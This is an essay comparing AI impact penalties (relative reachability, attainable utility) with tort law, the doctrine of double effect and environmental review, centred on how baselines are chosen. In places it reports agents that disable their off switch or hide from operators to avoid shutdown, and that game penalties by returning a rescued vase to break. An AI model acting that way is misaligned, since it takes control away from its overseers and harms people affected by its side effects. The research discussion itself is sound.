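# Harm, Causation and Double Effect in Law and Ethics as Models for AI Impact Measures

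## What an impact penalty is, and the claim that it needs no values

An impact penalty, also called an impact measure, reduces an artificial agent's reward in proportion to how far its actions change the world from a baseline, such as the world as it would have been had the agent done nothing. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The penalty is meant to discourage side effects, the damage an agent does while pursuing its goal because nobody thought to account for that damage in the reward. Some designers hoped that a penalty could identify large effects without any list of what people value. Courts, moral philosophers and planning authorities have judged side effects for much longer, and their practice can be used to test that hope.

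Krakovna (2018), a researcher at DeepMind, calls a side effect a disruption of the agent's surroundings that its objective does not require. If a robot carrying boxes breaks a vase it could have gone around, the broken vase is a side effect. When a robot makes an omelette, the broken eggs are not a side effect, because the task requires breaking them. Neither breakage can be undone, so a ban on all irreversible changes would protect the vase but also rule out the omelette.

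### The formula

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) replaces the ban with a penalty. It uses a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, including where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. At each step the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the present state and the action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. One action, the no-op, has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. Designers can run the no-op in a model of the world to work out what would have happened without the agent's act, and use that as the baseline. Other baselines are possible and lead to quite different behaviour.

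At time $t$ the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows the agent's action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state. The deviation measure $d$ turns the difference between those two states into a number. The designer chooses $\beta$, the number of points of reward the agent loses for each unit of deviation.

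Relative reachability, the deviation measure that Krakovna's group proposed, counts the states that have become harder to reach than they would be from the baseline. To work out how reachable a state $y$ is from a state $x$, let $N$ stand for how many steps the agent takes to get from one to the other under a policy $\pi$, and let $\gamma_r$ be a discount factor no greater than 1. Reachability is the expected value of $\gamma_r^N$ under the best policy:

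$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N}\big]$$

With $\gamma_r = 1$ the formula gives the probability of ever getting there under the best policy. A smaller factor makes distant states count as partly lost. If $\gamma_r$ is 0.99 and the robot would need 20 steps to mend the vase, the mended state has a reachability of about 0.82. Relative reachability is then the average loss over all states:

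$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\big)$$

In a world with four states, a robot is at A or B and a vase is whole or broken. The robot starts at A with the vase whole, and $\gamma_r$ is 1. If the robot does nothing, it can still reach all four states. If it walks through the vase to B, it can reach only the two states with a broken vase, so $d_{RR}$ is 2/4, or 0.5. If it walks around the vase, it can still reach all four states, so $d_{RR}$ is 0.

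The same numbers show how $\beta$ separates the vase from the eggs. Suppose the detour reduces the robot's reward by 2 points, an omelette adds 50, and breaking the eggs also closes off half the states. The deviation is 0.5 in both cases. Any $\beta$ above 4 makes the detour better than breaking the vase, and any $\beta$ below 100 leaves the omelette worth making, so the designer has a wide range to choose from. But only the task reward makes the eggs acceptable to break, since $d$ is the same for both. If the designer valued speed so highly that the detour reduced the reward by 60 points, every $\beta$ that permitted the omelette would also permit breaking the vase.

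Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with goals. Attainable utility is how well an agent could still achieve a given goal from where it now is. The designer supplies $n$ auxiliary reward functions, which are goals the agent never actually pursues, and the penalty depends on how much its ability to achieve them has changed. Write $V_i(s)$ for the best total the agent could collect from state $s$ under the $i$-th of these functions. The measure, in the form that Krakovna and colleagues give it, is then the average change:

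$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|V_i(s'_t) - V_i(s_t)\big|$$

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals: to keep a vase on display, to make a mosaic out of shards, and to stand by the window. If the robot does nothing, the best it could score on them is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. If it smashes the vase, the best scores are 0, 0.8 and 0.5. The absolute differences are 0.9, 0.3 and 0, which average 0.4.

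A quarter of that penalty comes from the mosaic, which the smash made easier. Turner and colleagues give a reason for penalizing gains as well as losses. If an agent will be shut down unless it acts, hiding from its operators makes it more able to achieve almost any goal than it would be in the baseline, where it is off. A penalty on losses alone would not count this. Krakovna and colleagues found the same problem when they gave an agent the option of disabling its off switch. With the agent's inaction from the start as the baseline, the agent was willing to disable the switch under penalties on decreases, but not under penalties on any difference. They also noted that a penalty on gains can hinder desirable change.

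Turner's own version compares one action $a$ with the no-op $\varnothing$, and divides the result by the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing:

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

$Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the highest total reward the agent can get under auxiliary goal $i$ if it starts with action $a$, and $\lambda$ has the same role as $\beta$. The division gives $\lambda$ a rough natural scale. In most of the test environments, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, so the agent could no longer achieve any auxiliary goal. The fraction was then 1 and the net reward was $1 - \lambda$, so an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished its task.

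### The hope of leaving values out

It is easy to tell a robot to cross a room, but much harder to list everything it should leave alone on the way, and an agent that optimizes the stated goal will sacrifice anything unstated for the slightest gain. Impact penalties were attractive because they seemed to make the list unnecessary. Turner and colleagues argue for this using the example of a factory robot. Spilt paint hampers every objective that needs a clean floor, and a wrecked machine hampers every objective that needs the machine. The hampered objectives include the correct one, whatever it is. So an agent that keeps its options open for arbitrary goals will often keep them open for the right goal as well, and its designers can correct it later. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner described the agent as "basically unaware" of the true human goal and still able to do well.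 *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post about DeepMind's work on the problem, more modestly suggests that it may be hard to guarantee that an agent learns the right goal, and more feasible to preserve the ability to pursue it.

The experiments gave this some support. Turner and colleagues drew their auxiliary reward functions at random, so the functions carried no information about what the designers wanted. They tested the agent on small boards where it could, among other things, irreversibly push a crate into a corner. They had expected to need an enormous number of random functions to protect anything that mattered if goals were unrelated to one another, but five were enough. The agent still failed a test with an off switch, because the effect of disabling the switch appeared too late for a one-step comparison to detect. The result is weaker evidence for a value-free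 penalty than it looks, because whoever built the boards had already chosen to include crates, walls, vases and people, and to leave out anything no one would care to protect.

In 2018 Turner listed conditions that any impact measure should meet. One was that it be value-agnostic, meaning that designers can define it without information about what people want or consider important. The share of once-accessible states that remain accessible would qualify, but a neural network trained to score how much bad change had occurred would not. He gave two reasons for this condition. First, impact measures are useful as insurance against a failure to teach machines human values, and a measure that relies on that teaching will fail when the teaching does. Second, a reliable measure of bad change would already solve the larger problem, since an agent could simply minimize it.

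In a note added to the list in July 2020, Turner disowned this way of grading impact measures and pointed to his later writing. He did not adopt the view that a measure must contain human values. His restated argument is that the danger comes from agents that gain power, because power helps with nearly any goal, and that penalizing an agent for becoming more powerful requires no particular knowledge of what people want.

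### The case against a value-agnostic measure

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah responded to Turner's list by arguing that no impact measure can be independent of values, rule out every catastrophic plan, and still leave the agent able to do useful work. If people had valued human supremacy at the game of Go above nearly everything else, the program AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, though its physical effects were tiny. A measure independent of values would have given AlphaGo the same score in that world as in ours. Safety alone is easy to achieve, he added. If reward never exceeds 1, a penalty of 2 on everything except inaction will provably stop the agent from doing anything, and by his count that useless penalty met almost every condition on the list.

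Shah acknowledged that he had not proved the claim. Turner replied that people do not have goals of that form. He argued that an agent can beat people at Go and still leave them able to switch it off, whereas real catastrophes destroy their ability to pursue many kinds of goals. He said he had yet to see a catastrophe with low objective impact. His reply may be right about losing control of a powerful machine, but it is less convincing about harms that are complete when they happen. Someone who wants never to cause extreme suffering, for example, fails the first time they cause it, however many options remain afterwards.

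Krakovna agreed with Shah, and credited him with the point, when she told AXRP in 2021 that it is probably impossible to build an impact measure that is both value-agnostic and useful. Her main worry was that nearly all the differences between two states of the real world, such as the positions of air molecules, matter to no one, and a goal drawn at random will mostly be about such differences. An agent with senses too coarse to detect the molecules might also miss poison gas. Turner objected that outside toy worlds he meant to define the auxiliary goals over what the agent observes, not over the state of the world, which would exclude molecules it cannot see. This removes some of the irrelevant detail, but the agent might still miss poison gas.

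Even in the toy case, the penalty depends on how the world is described. If the vase in the four-state example can be any of three colours, and the robot can repaint it while it is whole, there are eight states, six of them with a whole vase. Smashing the vase now puts six of the eight states out of reach, so $d_{RR}$ rises from 0.5 to 0.75, although the robot has broken the same vase. The person who chooses whether to include colour in the description is therefore also choosing how much the vase counts.

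This dispute keeps returning to an example from Stuart Armstrong's *Reversible changes* (2019). A robot has to cross a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands at the edge, its salts slightly different from those in the pool, and the robot's fastest route involves kicking the bucket in. Whether the robot can undo this depends on what people care about. If they just want a bucketful of water, it can dip the bucket back in. If they want the same balance of salts, perhaps because someone carefully balanced the water for an industrial process, restoring it will be long and difficult. If they want those very molecules, say because the water came from the last bath a beloved husband took before he died, the robot can't undo the change.

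Armstrong thinks that telling the robot to leave all buckets alone would not solve the problem, because almost every action is irreversible for somebody's purposes, and a robot that avoided all such actions would never move. The robot has to kick a bucket when nobody minds and there is something to gain, and both of those conditions are human judgments.

Michael Cohen, commenting under Armstrong's post, made the best case for managing without values. Many goals would use the water for something. If a salt mixture is expensive to make again, spilling it sets all those goals back by that expense, and if it is cheap they lose little. An attainable-utility penalty would therefore discourage spilling the industrial water more than spilling ordinary water, without any information about preferences. The argument works for things that are useful as means, but it doesn't help the widow, because her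 husband's bath water is no more useful than any other water. Across goals drawn at random, its loss looks the same as the loss of an ordinary bucketful. Her grief is also a fact about the world, and a measure could include it, but only if somebody had told the agent that grief counts for more than the ripples in the pool.

Turner replied in the same discussion that worrying about the water misses the point, which is to stop an agent from catastrophically taking power away from people. By that standard the bucket is not a counterexample, but the vase also stops being an example of what the penalty should prevent, because breaking a vase doesn't take power away from anyone.

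Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, reach Armstrong's conclusion using the example of a chemical plant. An AI system runs the plant for maximum output and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little waste, most of it toxic, over one that produces more waste, all of it harmless. Adjusting the size of the penalty does not help, because a large one shuts the plant and a smaller one leaves the risk of poison. Mass is a much cruder measure than relative reachability or attainable utility, which would probably count toxic waste as a loss of options. The paper's other example is harder to deal with. A plant that could capture carbon dioxide at no cost ought to do it, but a penalty on change discourages this.

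Several of the parties to the exchange agreed on a weaker claim. Krakovna wrote in reply to Armstrong that impact measures need not be value-agnostic, as long as they require less information about preferences than learning human values in general. She saw two ways to include that information. The first is to adjust the size of the penalty relative to the reward. If there is a fire on the far side of the pool, the designer sets a low $\beta$ and the robot kicks the bucket. The second is to weight the states. Relative reachability counts every state equally, but Krakovna and colleagues had already suggested giving each state a weight $w_s$, learned from human feedback, because people care about reaching some states much more than others. The environment may also contain some of the information, because people have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. For example, a vase standing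 whole on a table is evidence that someone wants it whole.

Armstrong said he fully agreed. He thought part of human values would be enough because people with very different values can agree on what counts as a low impact. Neither he nor Krakovna showed how large that part is. Krakovna told AXRP that she was not certain this approach would be easier than learning values outright, but that a separate low-impact term would at least make the reward easier for people to inspect.

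This work ran from about 2017 to 2021, mostly on gridworlds, which are simulated boards of a few dozen squares. Calculating relative reachability exactly requires a figure for every pair of states, which is infeasible for anything much larger. The agents of 2026 are mostly language models that operate software. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly considered the side effects of these agents when evaluating finished systems. The formula is still useful for breaking a judgment about side effects into its parts, because it requires a designer to specify a baseline, a measure of difference, a set of weights, and an overall strength for the penalty.

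### Three institutions that judge side effects

Human institutions make the same choices, usually without saying so. Few published works directly compare these institutions with impact penalties. Most of the parallels drawn here are inferences from how the two are structured, and neither lawyers nor computer scientists have proposed them.

A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation. The most common is negligence, which is harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell short of it, that the harm would not have happened without that failure, that the harm is among the consequences for which a person is legally responsible (proximate cause, or scope of liability), and that the claimant suffered a kind of loss the law recognizes. Under strict liability, which applies to blasting and some other dangerous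 activities, the claimant need not show any lack of care. A removal firm that carelessly breaks a customer's vase is liable for negligence, but a cook who breaks her own eggs is not. A court can decide both cases without measuring how much of the world has changed.

In moral philosophy, the doctrine of double effect holds that a person may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to intend. Its earliest known use is in Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. The doctrine usually sets four conditions: the act must be good or neutral in itself, the person must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good must be weighty enough to justify allowing the bad. Of the two household examples, only the vase is a side effect in this sense, since the cook breaks the eggs as a means. The doctrine still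 permits her to break them because a broken egg is not a bad effect, so anyone who applies the four conditions must already know which effects are bad.

An environmental impact assessment is a legally required study of a project's likely effects, done before an authority decides whether to approve the project. Officials first decide whether the project needs a study (screening) and then which effects and alternatives to examine (scoping). The study predicts the effects and compares the alternatives, and the public and other agencies can usually comment before the authority decides. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act has governed the actions of federal agencies since 1970. A categorical exclusion covers a class of actions that an agency has decided in advance normally needs no detailed study. If no exclusion applies and the agency does not know whether the effects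 will be significant, it writes a short environmental assessment, which ends either in a finding of no significant impact or in a decision to prepare a full environmental impact statement. That statement must cover the reasonably foreseeable effects, the alternatives (including taking no action), and any irreversible commitment of federal resources. The Act does not dictate the outcome, so an agency may still approve a project after fully describing the damage it would do.

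## Harm compared with what: baselines and entitlements

To judge how much harm an act did, a judge or a designer has to compare the result with some other state of affairs. In an impact penalty, that other state is called the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues compared three ways of choosing it. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began work. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began. The stepwise inaction baseline keeps everything the agent did earlier and replaces only its latest action with doing nothing. The starting-state and inaction baselines are the same in a room where nothing moves unless the robot moves it, but they differ when other people or natural processes also change the room.

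### Tests of the three baselines

The researchers built small simulated boards to expose the failures they expected. One is a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt moves a dish one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry customer eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it walks through the dish's square and knocks the dish off the belt. On another board, a vase sits on the belt and will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it in time. Removing it earns 50 points, and the episode lasts 20 steps, which leaves time to spare after the rescue.

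A simple learning agent trained for 10,000 episodes under each combination of baseline and deviation measure. For each combination, the researchers used the best of eight penalty strengths, ranging from 0.1 to 300. They averaged the results over 20 runs and scaled them so that 1 represents the behaviour they wanted and 0 the behaviour they wanted to avoid.

In the sushi restaurant, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it usually left the dish alone. With a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty and the starting-state baseline, the agent took the customer's food off the belt and scored 0. Once the customer has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the dish, and a starting-state penalty counts that loss against the agent even though the customer caused it. The same penalties gave nearly perfect scores with either inaction baseline, because the customer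 would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing. A cruder penalty, which measures only whether the agent can return to the baseline state, avoided the interference even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent cannot return to that state whatever it does. The penalty is therefore always at its maximum and does not affect the agent's choices.

The vase board gave the opposite result. The starting-state penalties did well because the vase was whole at the start. With the inaction baseline, discounted relative reachability scored 0, against 0.98 for an agent with no penalty. Under this penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its 50 points, then put the vase back and let it break. Without the agent, the vase would already have been broken by then, so a whole vase counted as a deviation from the baseline, and the penalty continued at every step until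 the vase broke.

The agent is penalized for rescuing the vase because the rescue delays its access to states where the vase is broken. If the vase had already broken, the agent could reach all the other such states quickly, but after a rescue it would first have to put the vase back and wait for it to break. A discount factor of 0.99 turns this delay into a small loss of reachability, which recurs at each remaining step. Without discounting, the delay makes no difference, and the agent left the vase safe when the undiscounted penalty counted only losses. When the penalty counted any difference, including gains, the agent always put the vase back.

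With the stepwise inaction baseline, every penalty did well on both boards. The agent receives the penalty for lifting the vase only once, in the same step as the reward, and from then on its baseline contains an unbroken vase.

Interference also appeared on larger boards. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) used 26 by 26 grids that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, where the number of living neighbours determines whether a cell comes alive or dies. In one task the agent had to remove unwanted red patterns near static green patterns and devices called spawners, which kept producing yellow growth at random. During training the agent received a fixed penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state, and the penalty was refunded if it restored the cell. The researchers chose this baseline partly because it does not require simulating the world without the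 agent. They did run such a simulation to grade the agents afterwards, comparing the board with the range of states it would have passed through had the agent never acted.

Agents trained without a penalty completed 76% of the removal task and scored 0.09 for damage to the yellow growth, about the same as untouched growth. A penalty of 0.5 per cell raised that score to 0.91, out of a maximum of 1, because the agents destroyed new growth to make the board look as it had at the start. Damage to the green patterns fell only from 0.28 to 0.23, and the average episode grew from 131 steps to 988. At a penalty of 1.5, the agents hardly damaged anything but completed only 1% of the task. But when agents had to build patterns instead of removing them, a penalty of 0.5 left the yellow score at 0.09.

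### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines avoid the sushi problem, but they rely on inaction being safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing at any moment, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so the agent is not penalized for spilling the coffee itself. Wainwright and Eckersley point to a worse possibility, that the agent takes its hands off the wheel because that seems least disruptive. Letting go is the no-op, so its deviation from the stepwise baseline is zero, while steering safely round the bend produces a large deviation. Lindner and colleagues add that the plain inaction baseline fails in the same way if the agent takes over a car that is already moving.

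Krakovna and colleagues suggest replacing the no-op with a safer policy, such as following the road, but say that such a policy is hard to define without reference to the task. A designer who chooses road-following has also decided what a driver is supposed to do, and the penalty then measures departures from proper driving.

The stepwise baseline has another problem. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Unless it closes the door, the wind will blow in and knock over a vase. If the penalty includes a forecast of later effects, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty. The plain inaction baseline would give it an incentive to close the door, but the same incentive led the other agent to put its rescued vase back on the belt.

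Lindner's group distinguish the two cases by their relation to the task. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent should close it again, whereas saving the vase was the reason for clearing the belt. No existing baseline makes this distinction. A designer could instead reward the agent for every moment the task stays finished, but then the agent would have a reason to resist being switched off. To build the distinction into the baseline, the designer would have to specify what each task is for.

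### Who harms whom

Courts have to choose a baseline whenever two neighbours want incompatible things. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued that the harm in such disputes is reciprocal, because protecting one party harms the other. Someone therefore has to decide which party may harm the other, and Coase thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. He criticised economists for usually assuming that one party harms the other and asking how to restrain the first.

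His main example is *Sturges v Bridgman*, an English case of 1879. A confectioner in Wigmore Street used two large mortars and pestles, one of which had stood in the same place for more than 60 years. A doctor moved into a neighbouring property in Wimpole Street, and for eight years the machinery did him no harm. Then he built a consulting room at the end of his garden, next to the confectioner's kitchen, and the noise prevented him from listening to his patients' chests. He sued, and the court ordered the confectioner to stop.

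A starting-state baseline would have favoured the confectioner, who was there first. The court gave his 60 years no weight because the noise had not been a nuisance until the doctor built his room. It reasoned that the opposite rule would hamper the development of land for housing. In *Bass v Gregory* (1890), by contrast, a pub had ventilated its cellar through a neighbour's well for more than 40 years, and the court treated that long use as proof of a right. Such history matters to a court because it has to decide whether past practice creates a right, though Coase thought it "about as relevant as the colour of the judge's eyes" to the economic question of which use was worth more.

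*Bryant v Lefever*, decided around the same time as the confectioner's case, shows more directly how a baseline determines who caused a harm. In 1876 the owners of a house rebuilt it with a higher wall and stacked timber on the roof. Their neighbour's chimneys had worked well for decades, but now his room filled with smoke whenever he lit a fire. A jury awarded him £40, but the Court of Appeal reversed the award. One of the judges held that the man caused the nuisance himself by lighting fires so near the wall. Coase commented that this is true only if one takes the wall as given. Removing either the wall or the fires would have kept the smoke out of the room.

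If each neighbour were an agent with its own inaction baseline, the penalty would count all the smoke against each of them, because either could have prevented it by doing nothing. Coase would have accepted that result, since he thought both should take the loss into account, but the penalty does not determine which of them has to give way.

In 1996, the legal historian Brian Simpson attacked the legal scholarship in Coase's discussion of *Sturges*. *What Did Ronald Coase Know about the Law of Tort?* (Campbell and Klaes, 2016) revisits the exchange between Simpson and Coase. The point about baselines depends only on the facts of the cases, so it would hold even if Coase had misread the judges' reasons.

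### Entitlements as baselines

The law calls the court's decision about whose interest prevails an entitlement. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) argue in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* that any legal system must set entitlements first. For example, it must decide whether people in a given situation are entitled to make noise or to have silence. The law "must start somewhere," even though people may later buy or sell the entitlement.

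Calabresi and Melamed wrote about legal entitlements, but an entitlement can also serve as the baseline of an impact penalty. Suppose that running a noisy machine is worth 60 to its operator and quiet is worth 40 to the neighbour. The choice of baseline determines who is penalised and by how much, even though the machine, the people and their preferences stay the same. If the baseline is quiet, starting the machine does 40 of damage, and the operator is penalised for it. If the baseline is noise, silencing the machine does 60 of damage, and whoever silences it is penalised.

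Whether this changes what happens depends on the strength of the penalty, $\beta$. Suppose one agent works for the operator and another for the neighbour, and each scores an action as its employer's gain minus $\beta$ times the other person's loss. The operator's agent starts the machine if $60 > 40\beta$, so if $\beta$ is below 1.5. The neighbour's agent silences it if $40 > 60\beta$, so if $\beta$ is below about 0.67.

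| Strength of the penalty | Quiet is the baseline | Noise is the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ below 0.67 | The operator's agent starts the machine | The neighbour's agent silences it |
| $\beta$ from 0.67 to 1.5 | The operator's agent starts the machine | The machine keeps running |
| $\beta$ above 1.5 | The machine stays off | The machine keeps running |

In the middle range the machine runs under either baseline, and running it is the more valuable use. Coase reached the same result for people who can bargain at no cost. If the neighbour is entitled to quiet, the operator can buy permission at a price between 40 and 60. If the operator is entitled to make noise, the neighbour will offer at most 40 to stop it, and the operator will refuse. But a cautious designer will choose a high $\beta$, and above 1.5 the outcome is the same as the baseline. A heavier penalty on impact therefore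 makes the result depend more on the choice of baseline.

Even when the outcome is the same, the neighbour is richer with a right to quiet and the operator is richer with a right to make noise. Calabresi and Melamed add that the starting entitlement may also change the amount of noise, even if bargaining is free, because what people will pay for silence depends partly on how much money they have.

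Calabresi and Melamed give three kinds of reason for choosing an entitlement: efficiency, the distribution of wealth, and other considerations of justice. Efficiency often favours placing a cost on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, which requires knowing what each party's activity is worth. To see whether any reasons remain besides efficiency and distribution, they imagine two neighbours, one who likes noise and one who likes silence, who can bargain freely and about whom nobody knows anything else. They find only two grounds for a decision, the relative worth of noise lovers and silence lovers, and consistency with society's other entitlements. A designer who wants a value-agnostic baseline is in much the same position, and can either copy existing entitlements, which contain other people's judgments about what matters, or choose arbitrarily.

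Calabresi and Melamed also separate who holds an entitlement from how the law protects it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement has to buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, a person may destroy it and pay a price that an official sets. Some entitlements are inalienable, meaning that even a willing holder may not sell them. An impact penalty works most like a liability rule, since the designer sets the penalty and the agent does the damage whenever the task is worth more than the penalty. An agent that had to get the neighbour's consent first would be under a property rule.

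### Formal definitions of harm

Philosophers have looked for a definition of harm that does not depend on the law. The most widely accepted is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an act harms a person if she would have been better off had the act not occurred. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned it into a formula. Let $a$ be the action, $x$ the circumstances, $y$ the outcome and $U$ the person's utility, a number for how well things go by her own preferences. Let $\bar a$ be a default action and $Y_{\bar a}$ the outcome it would have had in the same case. The harm is then

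$$h(a,x,y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\ U(\bar a,x,Y_{\bar a}) - U(a,x,y)\}\ \big|\ a,x,y\big]$$

They illustrate it with a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments therefore have the same survival rate, 80%. But compared with no treatment, Treatment 1 harms no one, since every patient who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. A harm-averse agent maximizes $U - \lambda h$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly it avoids harm. This has the same form as an impact penalty. The default action is the baseline, and the person's own preferences replace a count of reachable states.

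The formula already includes a lot of information about values, but someone still has to choose the default action $\bar a$. Suppose a patient with this disease dies because nobody treats him. Richens and colleagues say that a passing bystander with no duty of care did not harm him, because the default for a bystander is not to treat. A doctor whose guidelines called for Treatment 1 did harm him, because the default for a doctor is to treat. The expected harm of withholding treatment works out from their figures as 0 for the bystander and 0.3 for the doctor. This difference comes entirely from the doctor's duty, since both did the same thing and the patient was equally ill. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for finding the default and leave the choice to whoever is asking about harm. They consider this "a feature rather than a fault", because asking whether a treatment works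 also means little until someone says what to compare it with.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility instead of a default action. On their definition, an act harms someone if the person ends up below the default level and the act, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. Their simplest example is a customer who does not tip a waiter. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the default is the utility of receiving one, so the customer harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the customer only fails to benefit the waiter, even though the causes and utilities can be the same as in the United States. Beckers and colleagues decline to give a method for setting the default and say that reasonable people may disagree about it.

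Each group has found cases that are awkward for the other. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes the standard drug, and the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction to it. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took the default action and so did no harm under the formula, though the drug plainly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues answer that anyone asking whether the drug did harm should compare it with no drug. That gives a sensible verdict, but it changes the default to suit the question.

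In their own counterexample, a man has one dollar, a thief takes some amount from him through his credit card, and a sympathetic colleague then gives him the same amount. If the default is the dollar he started with, he has not fallen below it, so the theft does not count as harm under the definition. For the whole theft to count, the default has to rise with the amount stolen. The two definitions handle different cases well, but neither provides a way to derive the default from facts about causes and preferences alone. In later work, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) likewise defines the harm of a decision relative to a baseline decision that the user of the formula supplies.

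A dispute can also depend on which alternatives to include. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds, but its rules allow the driver ten seconds to react. It steers into a safety fence and injures the driver mildly. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the manufacturer can say that the car prevented something worse. The driver replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have escaped unhurt. Adding his option to the model changes the formula's result, but the formula cannot determine whether to include it.

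### Whether inaction is neutral

The standard baseline in environmental review is the no-action alternative. In 1981 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that advises US agencies on these reviews, distinguished two meanings of "no action". For a new project, such as a road, it means that nobody builds it. For a revision of a plan already in force, such as a forest management plan, it means that the agency carries on as before. This second baseline resembles the follow-the-road baseline for a car, because it compares a proposal with an established course of conduct.

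The choice of baseline can determine whether a project counts as having any effects. Suppose an old dam's licence is up for renewal. Renewing it has no effect on the fish compared with the dam's current operation, but a large effect compared with a river where the dam no longer operates. The Council also told agencies to include the predictable reactions of others in the no-action alternative. If refusing permission for a railway would lead a company to build a road and use trucks, the no-action alternative includes the road and the trucks. Since 2023, the National Environmental Policy Act itself has required agencies to analyse any negative environmental effects of not going ahead with a project.

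There is still a reasonable case for treating inaction as a machine's neutral default. Engineers can simulate it without asking what anyone wants. People also managed before the machine existed, so its absence seems a fair point of comparison. This default works well for a robot that carries boxes, but that is because it matches an entitlement that hardly anyone disputes: the robot, like a stranger, may not break other people's vases, though it doesn't owe anyone help.

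Calabresi and Melamed argue that the law takes a side even when it leaves things alone. If a court leaves the loss from a car accident with the victim, they say, the state has granted the driver an entitlement to be free of liability, and will enforce it by stopping the victim's friends from taking compensation by force. Their argument is about courts, which cannot avoid ruling for one side, and it does not show that a private person who does nothing has taken a side. It applies more closely to the designer of an agent, who has to choose a baseline and so determines which losses the agent will ignore.

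"Doing nothing" is also ambiguous for a machine that people have come to rely on. Krakovna and colleagues define it as a run of no-ops, and mention an earlier proposal that defines it as the agent never having been switched on. Suppose a system monitors hospital patients at night. Nurses would be watching the ward if the hospital had never installed the system, but nobody will be if it stops tonight. A missed alarm is therefore a harm compared with never installing the system, because a nurse would have noticed the problem, but not compared with a run of no-ops, because an idle system would have missed it too. A designer can simulate both worlds without any information about values, but needs a view of what the hospital owes its patients to choose between them.

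## Losses the law does not count as harm

Even when everyone agrees on the baseline, courts ignore many of the losses an act causes. Lawyers call such a loss *damnum absque injuria*, damage without a legal wrong. The person who suffers it has no claim, even if the person who caused it foresaw or wanted it. An impact penalty exempts such losses only if its designer includes the exemptions.

### Schools, hotels and furnaces

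A judge used the phrase in a 1410 case recorded in Boston University School of Law's *Legal History*, a database of medieval English law reports. Two grammar school masters in Gloucester sued a man who had opened a rival school in the town. They had charged 40 pence or two shillings a quarter for each child, but now they could get only 12 pence. Their lawyer compared them to the owner of a market, who could sue anyone who set up a competing market to his harm.

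The judge, William Hankford, replied with an example about mills. If my neighbour builds a second mill and mine becomes less profitable, I have no claim against him, but I do if he stops the water from running to my mill. A colleague, Robert Hill, added that teaching children was virtuous and charitable, and a relief to the people. The court also had a narrower ground, that education was a spiritual matter outside its jurisdiction. The masters lost and had to pay a penalty for bringing the case.

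The miller may lose the same amount of money either way, so the size of the loss cannot distinguish the two cases. Competition was sometimes grounds for a suit, as it was for the market owner. He usually held a grant from the Crown, whereas the schoolmasters, as Hill pointed out, had no property in their post.

John Stuart Mill generalized the point in the fifth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). Whoever wins a competitive examination or succeeds in a crowded profession gains from other people's disappointment. Mill thought the losers have no legal or moral right to be spared that disappointment, because everyone is better off if people can pursue their aims without worrying about causing it. He made exceptions for success by fraud, treachery or force.

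English courts applied much the same rule to competitors who set out to ruin a rival. In the *Mogul Steamship* case of 1889, which the study guide Casebriefs summarizes, a league of shipowners cut prices to drive another firm out of the tea trade from certain Chinese ports. The firm had no claim because the league had not used dishonesty, intimidation or similar illegal means. Modern competition law would forbid many such leagues, even though the loss to the excluded firm is no greater than before.

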